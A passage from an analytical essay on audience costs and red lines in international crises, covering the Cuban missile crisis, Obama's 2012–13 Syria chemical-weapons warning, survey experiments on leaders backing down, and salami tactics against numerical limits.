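He asked whether democratic leaders had deliberately made it hard for themselves to back down, whether their adversaries had understood that backing down would be politically difficult, and whether something else explained the outcome better. He gave the second question the most weight. As Slantchev summarises his conclusions, democratic leaders preferred not to commit themselves, their opponents took no notice when they did, and other factors mattered more. These included military preparations, intelligence about the other side's intentions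 and the behaviour of third countries.

Some of the leaders Trachtenberg studied were already willing to fight when they said so publicly. In the crisis of 1877–78, Britain opposed Russia's gains from its war with the Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg thinks Disraeli's government went public to make clear that it would fight unless Russia moderated its terms. The government had no wish to retreat and had made no precise promise that it could break. He reads David Lloyd George's 1911 speech at the Mansion House, during the second Moroccan crisis, the same way. The speech strongly affected how the crisis ended, but it expressed a willingness to fight that British leaders already had.

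The German side of the 1911 crisis looks more like Fearon's account. The foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up opinion at home partly to strengthen his bargaining position. This created an audience cost, but it neither won him the dispute nor made him fight. Germany gave way, and Trachtenberg himself says that its government paid "a huge political price" for accepting a humiliation.

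During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, seems to have bound himself by accident. Trachtenberg thinks he published diplomatic papers hoping to calm an excited public. Instead, many speeches followed, and he could no longer make even minor concessions. Snyder and Borghard add that the public and several ministers were already demanding firmness before he published anything, which makes it hard to say how much the publication changed.

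### Whether avoiding threats supports the theory

Slantchev agrees with Trachtenberg that leaders often avoid clear public threats, and that other factors explain many crises better. But he argues that this avoidance is evidence for audience costs. If leaders keep their threats vague so that public opinion won't restrict them, they must believe that failing to carry out a clear threat would hurt them. Trachtenberg's explanation therefore assumes that the penalty exists, though he disputes its importance.

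In *Going Private*, Matthew Baum examined every international crisis between 1946 and 1994 and found a similar reluctance among American presidents, who were less likely to speak out publicly when the national interests at stake were modest. He reasons that public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more politically damaging, and that a leader cannot be sure how the audience will react once he has engaged it.

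Neither observation shows that leaders fear being caught in an inconsistency. The presidents Baum studied may have feared blame for any failure the public was watching. Leaders also have diplomatic reasons to be vague, such as to avoid provoking the opponent. Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid binding threats mainly because carrying them out could be bad policy. Slantchev has shown that this avoidance is consistent with audience costs, but not that audience costs cause it.

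He also accuses Trachtenberg of contradicting himself, because opponents ought to notice public commitments that bind a leader, and a leader has no reason to avoid commitments that his opponents rightly ignore as worthless. This argument is less persuasive, because a leader and a foreign government do not have the same information. A prime minister may know exactly which colleagues would turn on him, while the government he is threatening has only a vague idea of his domestic position, so the threat could bind him without deterring anyone.

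Slantchev's objections to the evidence are stronger. Trachtenberg infers that Russia disregarded British opinion in 1878 from the advice of one ambassador, Shuvalov, who told his government not to let Britain's warlike public provoke it. That advice does not deny that public opinion would make it hard for Disraeli to compromise. Slantchev also argues that some of the twelve crises do not test the theory at all. In the first Moroccan crisis and the Berlin blockade, the governments did not want to risk war, and without that risk a public threat cannot work as the theory describes. For Iran in 1946, he cites Soviet documents showing that the Soviet Union withdrew its troops because Iran had promised it an oil concession. The withdrawal appeared to result from American pressure, but the credibility of American threats made no difference.

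### Cuba and a line declared in advance

Most of these threats came during a confrontation, but President Kennedy issued his warnings about Cuba in September 1962, before the missile crisis began. That makes the crisis the closest of these cases to a test of a red line.

Soviet weapons and technicians were arriving in Cuba that summer, and a Republican senator, Kenneth Keating, was publicising rumours of missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a memorandum in which one American official raised the question of "where and how we should draw the line". On September 4 Kennedy said in a statement, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*, that there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles on the island or of any other significant offensive capability. He added, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise."

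At a news conference on September 13, Kennedy promised that the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself and its allies if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union". He had made it fairly clear that he would tolerate antiaircraft missiles but not ground-to-ground missiles, and analysts could tell the two apart in aerial photographs. He had left open how he would respond to a violation. In his address of October 22, which CVCE has published, he reminded his audience that he had distinguished between the two kinds of missile the month before.

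Kennedy did not expect to have to enforce the line. According to Snyder and Borghard, American intelligence thought it highly improbable that the Soviets would send such missiles. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later said that the administration had issued the September 4 warning "because of the requirements of domestic politics". The warning also came too late to deter Khrushchev, who had already decided to send the missiles. Kennedy's mistake is useful to researchers because leaders usually avoid threats they expect to regret, and he made this one because he misjudged what Khrushchev would do.

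Kennedy regretted his September statements. On October 16, when he and his advisers first discussed the missiles, he said almost jokingly that the month before he should have said "that we don't care". He then added, seriously, that they had said they would not accept the missiles, and that he thought the risks would increase if the Soviets went ahead and the United States did nothing. This is the best evidence that the September statements constrained him, but it is unclear whether he was worried about American voters or about Khrushchev becoming bolder. When Bundy spoke later in the crisis of "two different audiences", he meant the Soviets and the NATO allies.

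Other remarks were plainly about politics at home. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon asked in a note whether the Republicans would win the House of Representatives if the missiles became operational. On October 23 Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. But neither man mentioned the September pledge in these remarks. Even before the public knew of the missiles, 70 percent of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba, though not war. The president would have been in serious trouble for accepting Soviet missiles there in October even if he had said nothing in September.

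Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, did discuss the pledge as a domestic problem, and he immediately looked for a limited way to honour it. He pointed out that the administration had announced only that it would act, not that it would invade, and he suggested intensive surveillance, a naval blockade and a warning against launching the missiles. Senator Richard Russell, whom Kennedy briefed just before the October 22 address, argued instead that the Soviets had received repeated warnings and that the United States should now assemble a force and clear the missiles out.

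Kennedy chose the blockade. To end the crisis, he publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He kept the Turkish promise secret mainly so that allies would not think him an unreliable protector. He and his brother also worried about looking too belligerent. Robert Kennedy remarked that the ordinary person might think the Soviet offer to trade missiles very reasonable, and would not understand why if the United States rejected it and bombed Cuba.

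The September line may well have helped to rule out doing nothing, but it did not lock Kennedy in. He had been vague about the response, so he could satisfy the pledge with a measure well short of an attack. Part of the settlement was also secret, which let him make a concession that no audience could punish him for.

Khrushchev considered American politics but misjudged them. He expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any missiles until after the congressional elections in November, when they would be operational and too dangerous to attack. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had warned him that the deployment would cause "a political explosion" in the United States. Khrushchev replied that he would not change his policy, and he consulted no experts on the United States. Later he publicly demanded that the United States give up its missiles in Turkey. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that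 it had not occurred to anyone that making the demand public would make it harder for Kennedy to accept.

Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg dismisses Gromyko's warning but relies on Shuvalov's advice in the earlier crisis. Gromyko's warning does show that a senior Soviet official could foresee the political pressure on Kennedy. But Trachtenberg argues that the information was available in Moscow and "had been ignored" (quoted in *Audience costs (Week 7)*).

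### What historians could have missed

Gartzke and Lupu doubt that archives can settle the matter. A leader who planned to exploit his own public would have good reason not to write the plan down, because citizens who found out might not cooperate. He might also sense that breaking a threat would hurt him without putting this into words. Missing documents are therefore weak evidence that a leader had no such motive. The objection is weaker for the Cuban missile crisis, because recordings captured Kennedy and his advisers privately discussing the pledge as a difficulty to manage.

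Schultz's objection is the selection effect, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco trace the "dark matter" label to his 2012 reply, *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now*. The effect leaves historians to find retreats that did leaders little political harm, and Suez may be an example. Eden could safely abandon his ultimatum because most voters had never wanted it, so his survival is weak evidence about what would happen to a leader whose voters cared about the threat.

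Snyder and Borghard answer that this defence goes too far. An audience cost makes a threat more credible only if the leader runs a real risk of incurring it, so there should be at least a few leaders who misjudged the opponent, backed down, and suffered for the broken threat itself. Kiderlen in 1911 may be one, although he had inflamed public opinion as well as made a threat. One possible case is very few for a mechanism that Fearon called crucial to understanding crises, although selection may hide others. Either way, a leader whose own words forced him into a war he did not want would be rare, since most leaders who speak in public take care to leave themselves a way out.

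## How leaders get out of a red line, and what happened over Syria

When a rival crosses a red line, the leader who drew it can fight or admit that the threat was empty, but she can also reinterpret the threat, respond with something milder, or explain why she has changed her mind. In one experiment, a president who gave a good explanation ended up more popular than one who had never made a threat. President Obama used several of these options in 2012 and 2013, after he publicly warned the Syrian government about its chemical weapons.

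### Telling the exits apart

Suppose Velia's president has threatened to bomb any naval base on the island. Dorran builds a dock there, and she does not bomb it. Her conduct could fall under any of four headings:

- Redefinition. She changes the stated meaning of her red line so that Dorran's conduct no longer counts as crossing it. She might say that a dock is not a naval base until warships use it.
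- Substitution. She accepts that Dorran has crossed the line but responds with something less than she threatened, such as closing Velia's ports to Dorran's ships.
- Excuse. She accepts that Dorran has crossed the line and does nothing, but gives a reason. She might cite new intelligence that bombing would bring a third country into the war.
- Backing down. She fails to carry out the threat in a way that her audience recognises as a failure.

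Whether a leader has backed down depends on both what she does and how the audience judges it, so backing down can overlap with the other ways out. If Velians find the president's distinction between a dock and a base ridiculous, she has both redefined her line and backed down. Classifying a new case therefore requires looking at how the leader described her response, and then at whether people at home accepted that description.

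Redefinition can be hard to tell from an honest reading of the original words. A useful test is what a listener would have understood when the leader first spoke. Some leaders build in the ambiguity from the start. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues quote an April 1861 letter, written after the attack on Fort Sumter, in which Abraham Lincoln denied any purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". Two months later he authorised an offensive there. Lincoln had promised restraint rather than threatened force, but a leader can put the same loophole in a threat.

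When a leader's threat is vague about the response, it is also hard to tell whether the leader later substituted a milder one. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba was milder than an air strike, but his September warning was vague, so the blockade arguably fulfilled it.

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 study of crises lists the arguments that leaders use to escape a commitment. Snyder and Borghard summarise the list and add illustrations. The last column here applies the terms defined above.

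| What the leader argues | Illustration | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's act was not of the kind the threat covered | The missiles are not offensive missiles | Redefinition |
| The opponent's concessions on other issues removed the need to act | Germany gives up its claims in Morocco but gains part of Cameroon | Excuse |
| A cheap action has already carried out the threat | A boycott of the opponent's Olympic Games | Substitution |
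| The response will come later, or indirectly | A larger defence budget | Substitution |

A promise to respond later differs from the other arguments because the audience cannot judge it immediately. The leader has not yet failed to respond, and she may hope that people will have lost interest by the time her failure is clear.

An opponent can help the leader save face by making other excuses available. The leader can then call the setback minor, defer to the opinion of neutral countries, or say the case is unique and so sets no precedent. She can also point to a rule that decided the matter, as a government could when a plebiscite settled the future of the Saar.

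These exits weaken the threat if the rival expects them, as Snyder and Borghard point out. The irresolute Velian president would lose 16 by leaving the naval base alone (10 for the base and 6 for breaking her word) and 15 by bombing it. An excuse that removed only a quarter of the penalty would reduce the 16 to 14.5, and she would leave the base alone. Closing the ports would have a similar effect if it halved the penalty and added a loss of 1 for Velia, since her total loss would then be 14. Dorran's leaders will build the base if they expect her to find an exit, even if they don't know which one.

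### What an exit is worth in approval

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether citing new information protects a president who backs down from a threat. Their American respondents read about a president who threatened to send troops against an invading country and then sent none. In one version, he explained that new information had shown involvement to be against American interests, and military experts agreed. Of those who read this version, 39 percent approved of his conduct, compared with 33 percent approval for a president who had stayed out from the beginning. That difference could have arisen by chance, but the usual penalty for an empty threat had disappeared.

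The president in their study never went to war, so the study could not show whether a leader with an excuse would do better by retreating or by fighting. Levy and colleagues added that comparison in the summer of 2014. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and randomly assigned about 370 to each of six versions of the story.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% |
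| Threatened force, and used it | 53% |
| Threatened force, then did nothing | 29% |
| Threatened force, then did nothing, citing new information | 65% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% |

The president who dropped his threat without an explanation did 22 points worse than the one who stayed out and 24 points worse than the one who fought. When he gave an explanation, he did 14 points better than the one who stayed out and 12 points better than the one who fought. The explanation therefore turned the penalty into an advantage. A president who expected these reactions and had such information to cite would have a political reason to retreat.

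Levy and colleagues also found that dropping the threat without explanation raised the share of respondents who considered the president incompetent by more than 30 percentage points, compared with staying out. Citing new information greatly reduced this effect, and also reduced the damage respondents saw to the country's reputation. This fits Nomikos and Sambanis's view that voters punish apparent incompetence more than inconsistency, because an explanation lets voters attribute the change of course to good judgement.

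Some of the 14-point advantage may reflect approval of a policy that experts recommended. Respondents in the "new information" version learned that experts opposed intervention, while those who read about a president staying out did not. Isolating this effect would require another version, in which the president stays out from the start on the same expert advice.

Nobody in the story disputed the president's explanation, either. A real opposition party would ask to see the intelligence and find a retired general who disagreed. But a president does not need both the intelligence services and the military to cooperate for the excuse to work. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues found that new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the audience cost on its own. Intelligence had a slightly larger effect, and voters are less able to check it than expert agreement.

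The participants were also younger and better educated than average. About 86 percent were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. The results were similar across groups within the sample, which makes it less likely that age or education explains them.

The excuse raised approval by only 10 points, instead of 36, for a president who had promised to stay out and then fought. Respondents were somewhat more likely to assume that this president had learned something new, even when the story did not mention it, so the excuse may have told them less. In *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, such a president faced no penalty that an excuse could remove.

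Leaders who have no good reason for inaction can still do something less than they threatened, such as imposing sanctions after threatening military force. Erik Lin-Greenberg calls this "backing up" in *Backing up, not backing down* (2019). He found that it reduces the audience cost compared with doing nothing, much as Quek and Johnston found in China. Levy and colleagues did not test a substitute action, so their study and Lin-Greenberg's do not establish whether sanctions protect a president as well as a persuasive explanation would.

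Substitution works less well on the rival. *Signals or substitutes?*, a dissertation, argues that economic sanctions can satisfy a public that wants its leaders to "do something" when those leaders are unwilling to fight. The target can work this out and will expect a resolute leader to threaten force directly, so it may take sanctions as a sign that the leader lacks resolve. A response that reduces the audience cost at home could therefore encourage the rival to cross the line again.

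Evidence on redefinition is less direct, because experiments have mostly studied presidents who admit that they changed course. But a vague threat is easier to redefine, and studies have compared vague threats with clear ones. Trager found that presidents lost less approval for failing to carry out a vague threat than a clear one. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats, cites a similar result by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf, whose respondents punished leaders more for dropping explicit nuclear threats than ambiguous ones. Neither result shows how people react when a leader later reinterprets a clear statement.

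Excuses appear to work on a president's opponents as well as his supporters. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, respondents from both parties were more forgiving of both Trump and Obama when the president said that retreat was in America's interest. Hawks are probably harder to satisfy, since much of the anger at the retreat itself comes from them. An excuse for not fighting also does little to placate doves who disliked the threat.

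The rival can also help a leader back down. In *Untying Hands* (2022), Quek tested three ways for a state to give its opponent "the freedom to concede": making a counterthreat, offering reassurance, and appealing to a norm. He found that they could reduce both the audience costs of backing down and the perceived damage to the country's reputation. It seems odd that a counterthreat would help, especially since Chinese respondents gave their leaders no credit for retreating under American military threats. *Out of the Loop Again* suggests that a counterthreat might work by providing new information. A leader can cite an explicit nuclear threat from the other side to justify changing course.

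### Obama's warning of August 2012

On August 20, 2012, 17 months into the Syrian conflict, Obama made an unscheduled appearance in the White House briefing room. Most questions were about his re-election campaign, but one reporter asked whether he envisioned using the American military in Syria, if only to keep the country's chemical weapons safe.

According to the White House transcript, Obama replied that he had not ordered military engagement "at this point". He said the red line "for us" was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which he said "would change my calculus". He then promised "enormous consequences" if the weapons were moved or used.

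Obama's warning was vague about both what would cross the line and what would follow. He didn't specify how many weapons made "a whole bunch" or what a change in his calculus would mean. But he was answering a question about military force, and journalists took his answer as a threat to use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) described it as a red line for American military intervention.

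By early December, news organisations were reporting that Syria had moved some of its chemical weapons and was preparing them for use. On December 3 Obama warned Bashar al-Assad, the Syrian president, that there would be consequences if he made "the tragic mistake of using these weapons". Obama did not mention moving them. Borghard and Snyder noticed the omission in *Evading Invasion*, their article published that month, and quoted a White House spokesman, Tommy Vietor, who had told the *New York Times* that "moving around" meant proliferation, such as allowing Hezbollah to obtain the weapons.

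Vietor's reading redefined the red line. It had some basis, because Obama had also spoken in August of weapons "falling into the hands of the wrong people". But Obama had then promised consequences for "movement on the chemical weapons front", and few listeners would have thought this excluded the Syrian army moving its own weapons to use them.

The administration had a strong reason to prefer the narrower reading. Borghard and Snyder cite reports that securing Syria's chemical weapons would take 75,000 ground troops. An unnamed official told the *New York Times* that "we're kind of boxed in", because the president's credibility was at issue but the options were limited.

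### From small-scale use to a finding

On April 25, 2013, the White House wrote to Senators John McCain and Carl Levin that intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin "on a small scale".

That afternoon, a White House official explaining the letter told reporters that the president's red line was the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorist groups, which confirmed December's revision. He did not repeat the words "a whole bunch", so in principle even a small attack now counted. But he then said that Syria would cross the line "when we firmly establish that there has been chemical weapons use". In August the trigger had been an act by Syria, but now it also required proof that satisfied the White House.

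The official said that intelligence assessments were not enough and that the evidence had to be "airtight". He referred to America's history with intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, evidently meaning the mistaken claims that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The evidence did have gaps, since analysts did not know who had handled the samples before they received them. Caution was reasonable, but it also gave Obama more time. The statement redefined the red line and promised a later response.

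A reporter immediately asked whether anyone could meet such a standard in the chaos of Syria. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney* (2013), another reporter asked Carney the next day whether the delay gave Assad reason to doubt that the United States was serious, and Carney said no. RFE/RL reported that on April 30 Obama said the United States did not know how or when the weapons had been used, or "who used them". The official on the April 25 call had been more definite, saying that any chemical weapons used in Syria had very likely come from the government.

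Another disadvantage of requiring proof was that Syria controlled much of the evidence. The White House said in the *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* (2013) that Syria had prevented a comprehensive investigation by refusing the United Nations access. By refusing access, a government can prolong doubt about its own violation for as long as the other side insists on certainty.

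The same statement, issued on June 13, ended the argument about proof. Davenport and Horner, in *U.S. Says Chemical Weapons Used in Syria*, report that American intelligence agencies now had "high confidence" that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times over the previous year. Time's *Red Line Crossed* (2013) gave an American estimate of 100 to 150 deaths.

Obama responded by increasing aid to the Syrian opposition, as the American Forces Press Service's *White House Assesses Assad Used Sarin, Will Boost Opposition Aid* (2013) reported. This was substitution, because he accepted that Syria had crossed the line but did something milder than the military intervention most people thought he had threatened. The loose wording of his August statement helped him again. He had said that the use of chemical weapons would change his calculations, and giving the rebels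 more help was a change, even if it was not an enormous consequence for Assad.

### Ghouta, Congress and the disarmament agreement

Early on August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from 281 to more than 1,700. By August 30 the American government had declared with high confidence that Syrian forces were responsible. Rice (2013), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice on the UN’s Report*, later described the use of sarin as "on a large scale", in contrast to the "small scale" of the April and June announcements.

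The attack made it hard for Obama to redefine the red line again. It was too large to dismiss as minor, and doubts about the evidence would not have justified months of further investigation. More aid to the rebels would have looked inadequate, since he had already offered it in response to a much smaller violation. If the attacks had grown more gradually, he might have been able to redefine the line each time.

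On August 31 Obama announced that he had decided on military action but would first ask Congress to authorise it. The British House of Commons had voted against taking part two days earlier. The proposed Senate resolution would have allowed 60 days of military action, with a possible extension.

Obama's request to Congress postponed the response and would have let him blame Congress if it refused. He may simply have wanted legislators to share responsibility for a war that most Americans did not want. He would have had reason to consult Congress whether he feared punishment for inaction or for an unpopular attack, so the request does not show which worried him.

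At a news conference in Stockholm on September 4, a reporter asked Obama whether he needed a strike to preserve his credibility. "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," he answered, citing an American law on Syria and the treaty banning chemical weapons, which governments representing 98 percent of the world's population had signed. *Two Red Lines* (2013), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, quotes him as adding, "my credibility is not on the line." He said the credibility at stake was that of the international community, America and Congress.

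Farley (2013), in *Obama's Blurry Red Line*, a FactCheck.org review, agreed that the world had long condemned chemical weapons. But neither the treaty nor the law authorised the United States to use force on its own to enforce the ban. The threat to do so had come from Obama, who had used the words "for us" twice. In April, one of his officials had told reporters that Obama was "the one who laid down that marker".

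Obama's Stockholm answer does not quite count as redefinition, because he still maintained that Syria had crossed the line. He was changing whose promise it was, so that Congress and the world would share responsibility with him if no strike took place. The answer is best classified as an excuse offered in advance. It was also an argument for striking, since legislators who believed Congress had helped draw the line might feel obliged to enforce it.

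Five days later, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia, Syria's main ally, took up the idea. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and Congress never held one. On September 14 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's stockpile by mid-2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day, and the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan on September 27.

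This exit counts as an excuse because it resembles the argument that an opponent's concessions have removed the need to act. It was an unusually strong excuse because Syria's concession concerned the weapons that had prompted the red line. Russia also made it easier for Obama not to attack, which is roughly what Quek calls untying an opponent's hands.

### How far the line bound him

Opinion polls give little support to the idea that voters were forcing Obama to keep his word. Around the start of September, the Pew Research Center found that 29 percent of Americans favoured air strikes on Syria and 48 percent opposed them. A week later, opposition had risen to 63 percent. After he turned to diplomacy, 67 percent approved of his decision to delay the strikes and 23 percent disapproved. His overall approval rating in Gallup's polls stayed in the mid-forties throughout.

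Borghard and Snyder had predicted something like this in December 2012. They argued that if audience costs worked as the theory describes, the August warning should have deterred Assad from moving his weapons, or Obama should have carried out his threat, or voters should have punished him if he didn't. Instead, Assad moved the weapons and Obama reinterpreted the warning. They expected Obama to lose little support because Americans did not want another war in the Middle East and would care more about the policy than about his consistency. They noted that the *New York Times*, which had noticed the inconsistency, already favoured firmer action in Syria.

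The polls of September 2013 support the prediction, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Americans did oppose military action, as Snyder and Borghard's "smoking gun" test requires. But by the time pollsters asked about the decision not to strike, it came with a plan to remove the weapons, which gave Obama a good reason to offer. The polls therefore don't show how Americans would have reacted if he had left the attack on Ghouta unanswered.

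Obama was also in his second term and could not run again, which limited what voters could do to him. Polls can miss other political damage, since a president can lose standing among officials, allies and commentators while most voters remain satisfied. Leon Panetta, who was defense secretary when Obama issued the warning, wrote in 2014 that the failure to enforce it had hurt American credibility.

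The opposing view is that the red line brought a reluctant president to the edge of war and frightened Syria into disarming. By the summer of 2013 the conflict had killed more than 100,000 people, and Obama had kept American forces out of it. Ten days after Ghouta, he said he had decided to strike. In *Remarks On Syria Delivered By Susan Rice*, a speech of September 9, Rice (2013) said that Obama had concluded after careful consideration that military action was in the national security interest. The official who felt "boxed in" had worried about presidential credibility nine months earlier, so Obama's critics did not invent the concern.

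The timing also suggests that the threat of an attack helped produce the agreement. Syria had stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention since countries began signing it in 1993, but joined within a week of Kerry's remark. Assad and the Russians evidently thought an American strike was possible, even though Congress looked likely to vote against one.

Neither point shows that audience costs were at work. If Obama felt bound, the pressure more plausibly came from his concern for American credibility abroad or from the attack itself than from voters, most of whom opposed a strike. Assad may have feared a strike, but hardly because he expected the American public to punish Obama for holding back. By the time of the agreement, Obama had also announced a decision to attack, and American warships were in position to carry it out. That threat was more specific than his August 2012 warning, which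 had not prevented the smaller attacks or the one on Ghouta.

In April 2017, after another sarin attack, President Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base. He had not drawn the red line, and in 2013 he had publicly urged Obama not to attack. His strike makes it even harder to credit Obama's promise with an effect, because it shows that a president may use force over chemical weapons without having promised to. But Trump blamed Obama for failing to enforce the line, so he may also have been trying to repair American credibility.

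The agreement probably did more against chemical weapons than a limited strike would have. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014. But the agreement did not end chemical attacks, and the use of sarin in 2017 showed that disarmament had been incomplete. Judged by whether it protected Syrians from chemical weapons, Obama's threat was a partial success. That success came only after the red line had failed, and Obama did not have to enforce the threat to get it.

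## Why a line on a gradually growing quantity binds less

Obama could not explain away the attack on Ghouta, because it killed hundreds of people in a single morning. But many of the things states fear in a rival, such as fleets, arsenals and stocks of nuclear material, grow gradually over several years. A leader who draws a red line on one of them is limiting how much the rival may have, rather than forbidding a particular act.

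Suppose Velia's president announces that Velia will bomb Dorran's missile sites if Dorran ever has more than 100 missiles on its side of the strait. Dorran has 80 and adds five a month. It passes the limit in the fifth month, and nothing happens that anyone in Velia would notice. Newspapers could have printed a photograph of the naval base, but a photograph of the 101st missile would look the same as one of the 99th.

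Each delivery also does little harm compared with a war. If each missile harms Velia's security by 0.2 units, five more do 1 unit of harm, while bombing the sites would do 60. The president therefore does better to wait each month, even though the deliveries may together add up to an arsenal worth fighting over.

She also controls most of the evidence. Opposition politicians could have seen the naval base for themselves, but the missile count comes from her own government's satellites and spies. If their estimates range from 85 to 120, she can stress the lower figure without lying, or publish nothing.

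### When a leader enforces the line

Under a simple rule, a leader enforces a red line if the net cost of acting (its costs minus its gains) is below the expected audience cost. The expected audience cost is the chance that the public sees a default, multiplied by the penalty it would then impose. The earlier Velian examples assumed that the public would see any default.

Bombing loses the president 60 and destroying 100 missiles gains her 20, so she loses 40 on balance. Suppose voters would impose a penalty of 50 for a broken promise. If the breach is clear, voters are certain to see that she broke her promise by not bombing, so she bombs because the expected penalty of 50 is greater than 40. The expected penalty falls to 15 if the breach is unclear and voters have only a 0.3 chance of seeing a broken promise, so she leaves the missiles alone.

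The chance can be as low as 0.3 even when the public is attentive. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that anyone outside the government learns that Dorran has passed 100, a 75 percent chance that voters believe the report over an official denial, and a 50 percent chance that those who believe it see a broken promise rather than a technicality. These multiply to 0.3.

The president can also make a clear breach ambiguous herself, for example by saying that she only ever meant missiles that were fuelled and ready to fire. Suppose restating the line exposes her to ridicule, a loss of 5, but lowers the chance of a perceived default to 0.3. Her total loss from redefining the line is then 20 (5 plus 15), half the net loss from bombing, so she redefines a line that she would otherwise have enforced.

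The 5 represents a real loss. Schelling described how, after the Wall went up, the United States tried to shed its commitment in East Berlin by arguing in retrospect that the Soviets had not violated any essential Western right. He thought the argument "not fully persuasive" and believed Washington had lost something in the episode. He pointed out that if leaders could cancel commitments with a statement, nobody would have valued the commitments to begin with. But the president doesn't need to persuade everyone. With these numbers, the president gains by restating the line as long as doing so brings the chance of a perceived default below 0.7.

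Dorran's arsenal keeps growing in the meantime, and so does the gain from destroying it. At 0.2 per missile, the president would eventually bomb in every version of the story, but at very different points:

| Situation | Gain needed before she bombs | Missiles Dorran has by then |
|---|---|---|
| Plain breach, and she cannot restate the line | More than 10 | Just over 100 |
| Plain breach, but she can restate the line | More than 40 | Just over 200 |
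| Blurred breach | More than 45 | Just over 225 |
| She never made a promise | More than 60 | Just over 300 |

In the first case she bombs as soon as Dorran passes the limit, because the gain is already 20. When the breach is blurred, the promise still brings the bombing forward from 300 missiles to 225, but she now acts mostly because of the missiles themselves. Beyond 300 she would bomb even if she had never mentioned a limit. An observer who remembered her speech could easily attribute her decision to the promise when the size of the arsenal had caused it.

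A growing threat can also make action less likely, because Dorran can fire its missiles in retaliation. If each missile above 100 adds 0.2 to both the cost of bombing and the gain from it, the net cost stays at 40 however many Dorran builds. The president would then bomb only if the breach was plain and she could not restate the line.

### Salami tactics

A rival that understands this will take what it wants in small pieces. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the method's usual name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. In the late 1940s Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their parties, which he cut off "like slices of salami".

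Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War and illustrated it with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, since he isn't "in" yet. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

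The method works because almost every commitment has a threshold below which nobody expects a response. Schelling's example was a few drunken soldiers wandering over a border, which would not start a war however sacred the border was. A rival can test the threshold with a small trespass, then call it an accident if it meets resistance or use it as a precedent for going further if it doesn't. If no sharp line separates minor violations from major ones, Schelling wrote, an intruder can proceed "by imperceptible degrees" without ever presenting the challenge that would trigger the promised response.

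Maass finds that salami tactics appeal more to a state when its opponent would suffer heavily from retaliating and is unlikely to reverse the state's gains. His frequent example, according to Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II*, is China's military bases in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea. Once a base is there, another state has to do something more aggressive than building to remove it, so the state defending the old position must risk starting a war.

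A rival can weaken a leader's limit on an amount without planning to. Dorran may add five missiles a month because its factory makes five a month. This steady growth erodes the president's commitment in small steps, whether or not anyone in Dorran has thought about her domestic position. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, describes the same difficulty with red lines for AI research, where smooth progress may never justify declaring that a rival has crossed one.

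Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time before it discovered that American patience had limits. Kennedy had tolerated months of Soviet arms deliveries, but he acted when he found ground-to-ground missiles, a different kind of weapon that he had ruled out by name. If he had instead set a limit on the tonnage of Soviet arms, it is hard to see which shipment would have started the crisis.

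Schelling suggested backing commitments whose details are bound to be ambiguous with a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable". If a state sometimes reacts violently to a trespass it could have ignored, rivals will be more careful about looking for loopholes. This might well deter them, but it has little to do with audience costs, since voters who can punish a president for breaking her word would hardly punish her for failing to overreact.

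### What could make the crossing plain

By the same rule, one way to make a limit on an amount bind more is to set it at a round number. Schelling excepted round numbers from his doubts about numerical limits. They can serve as focal points, which are outcomes that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. If the president has said "100" on television, her opponents, the newspapers and Dorran's own planners will all watch for that figure and know that the others are watching, even though there is no military reason to care more about the hundred-and-first missile than the ninety-ninth. A limit on "a large missile force" would give them no specific figure to watch for.

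A round number limits how much a rival may have without specifying what to count. In May 1935 Germany was proposing a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's. Churchill (1935), in *Defence Policy*, a speech to the House of Commons, assumed this meant 35 percent of the tonnage. He pointed out that a new German fleet of that tonnage could be worth far more than 35 percent of the British fleet, because 12 of Britain's 15 battleships dated from his time at the Admiralty more than twenty years before. A leader can exploit the same ambiguity by keeping the number and changing the unit, as Velia's president does when she decides that only fuelled missiles count.

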